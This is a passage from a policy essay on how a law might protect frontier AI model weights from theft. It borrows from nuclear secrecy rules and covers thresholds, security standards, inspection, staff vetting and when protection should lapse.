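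The danger of a publication also matters to courts. In 1979 a federal judge relied on the Atomic Energy Act to temporarily bar the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar material. A court might accept a ban on publishing a model that would clearly help people build weapons of mass destruction, but it would probably want stronger evidence than the number of operations used to train it.

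Even a law aimed only at theft could affect speech if it copied the wording of nuclear secrecy law. A statute that binds anyone who "acquires" weights would cover a reporter who receives a leaked file or a researcher who downloads one to study its flaws. Congress could reduce this effect by punishing people who steal weights or knowingly pass them on, and requiring anyone else who has a copy only to delete or secure it.

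### What a rule for weights would have to settle

Whichever route the government took, it would first need a threshold for deciding which weights to protect. A limit based on training operations, as in the 2025 export rule, is predictable but can miss a dangerous model that was trained efficiently. Testing what a model can do measures the danger more directly, but it can't happen until the weights exist. A sensible rule could combine the two. Large training runs would trigger testing, the results would set the level of protection, and the developer would have to guard the weights as if they were dangerous until testing was finished. The rule would also have to cover late checkpoints and smaller models trained on a large model's answers.

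The security standard could list measures or name the attackers that a developer must be able to stop. Compliance with a list is easy to inspect, but lists become outdated. The Safeguards Information rules still specify the two envelopes for a mailed document and the width of shredded paper. A goal such as stopping a criminal syndicate stays relevant for longer, but a developer and an inspector may disagree about whether a system meets it. Mitch and colleagues favour combining the two approaches. For weights, the fixed list could be limited to central storage, a cap on outgoing data, and two people's approval for any copy. Regular break-in tests would show whether the developer's other defences worked.

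Given defence contractors' record with self-assessment, inspection should not depend on the company's own score. Frontier developers are few enough for government teams to visit them all. Permanent examiners would learn a company's systems better than yearly visitors, but they might grow too close to the staff they inspect. Examiners with detailed access to the servers would also be potential insider threats, so they would need at least as much screening as the employees.

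A fingerprint check and a trustworthiness decision would be a reasonable minimum for people who can copy weights or change the systems that guard them. The government could add a check on foreign records and outside business interests, and repeat the process at set intervals. Researchers who use the model only through a restricted interface would not need this vetting, which would keep the cost down.

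Finally, the rule should say when protection ends. Under the nuclear rules, protection for shipment schedules ends 10 days after the last shipment in a series, because by then nobody can use them to attack a convoy. Controls under the 0Y521 series last one year unless extended. Protection for weights could lapse when someone lawfully publishes an equally capable model, or after a year unless the regulator renews it. A leak should not end protection automatically, because a thief could then free every other holder from the rule by posting the file online. Under the nuclear rules, the NRC makes or approves the decision to release information, or whoever decides must consult the person who first designated it. A regulator for weights could use the same power to keep penalties in place while the authorities tried to remove the copies, then end protection if the model had spread too widely to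 contain.
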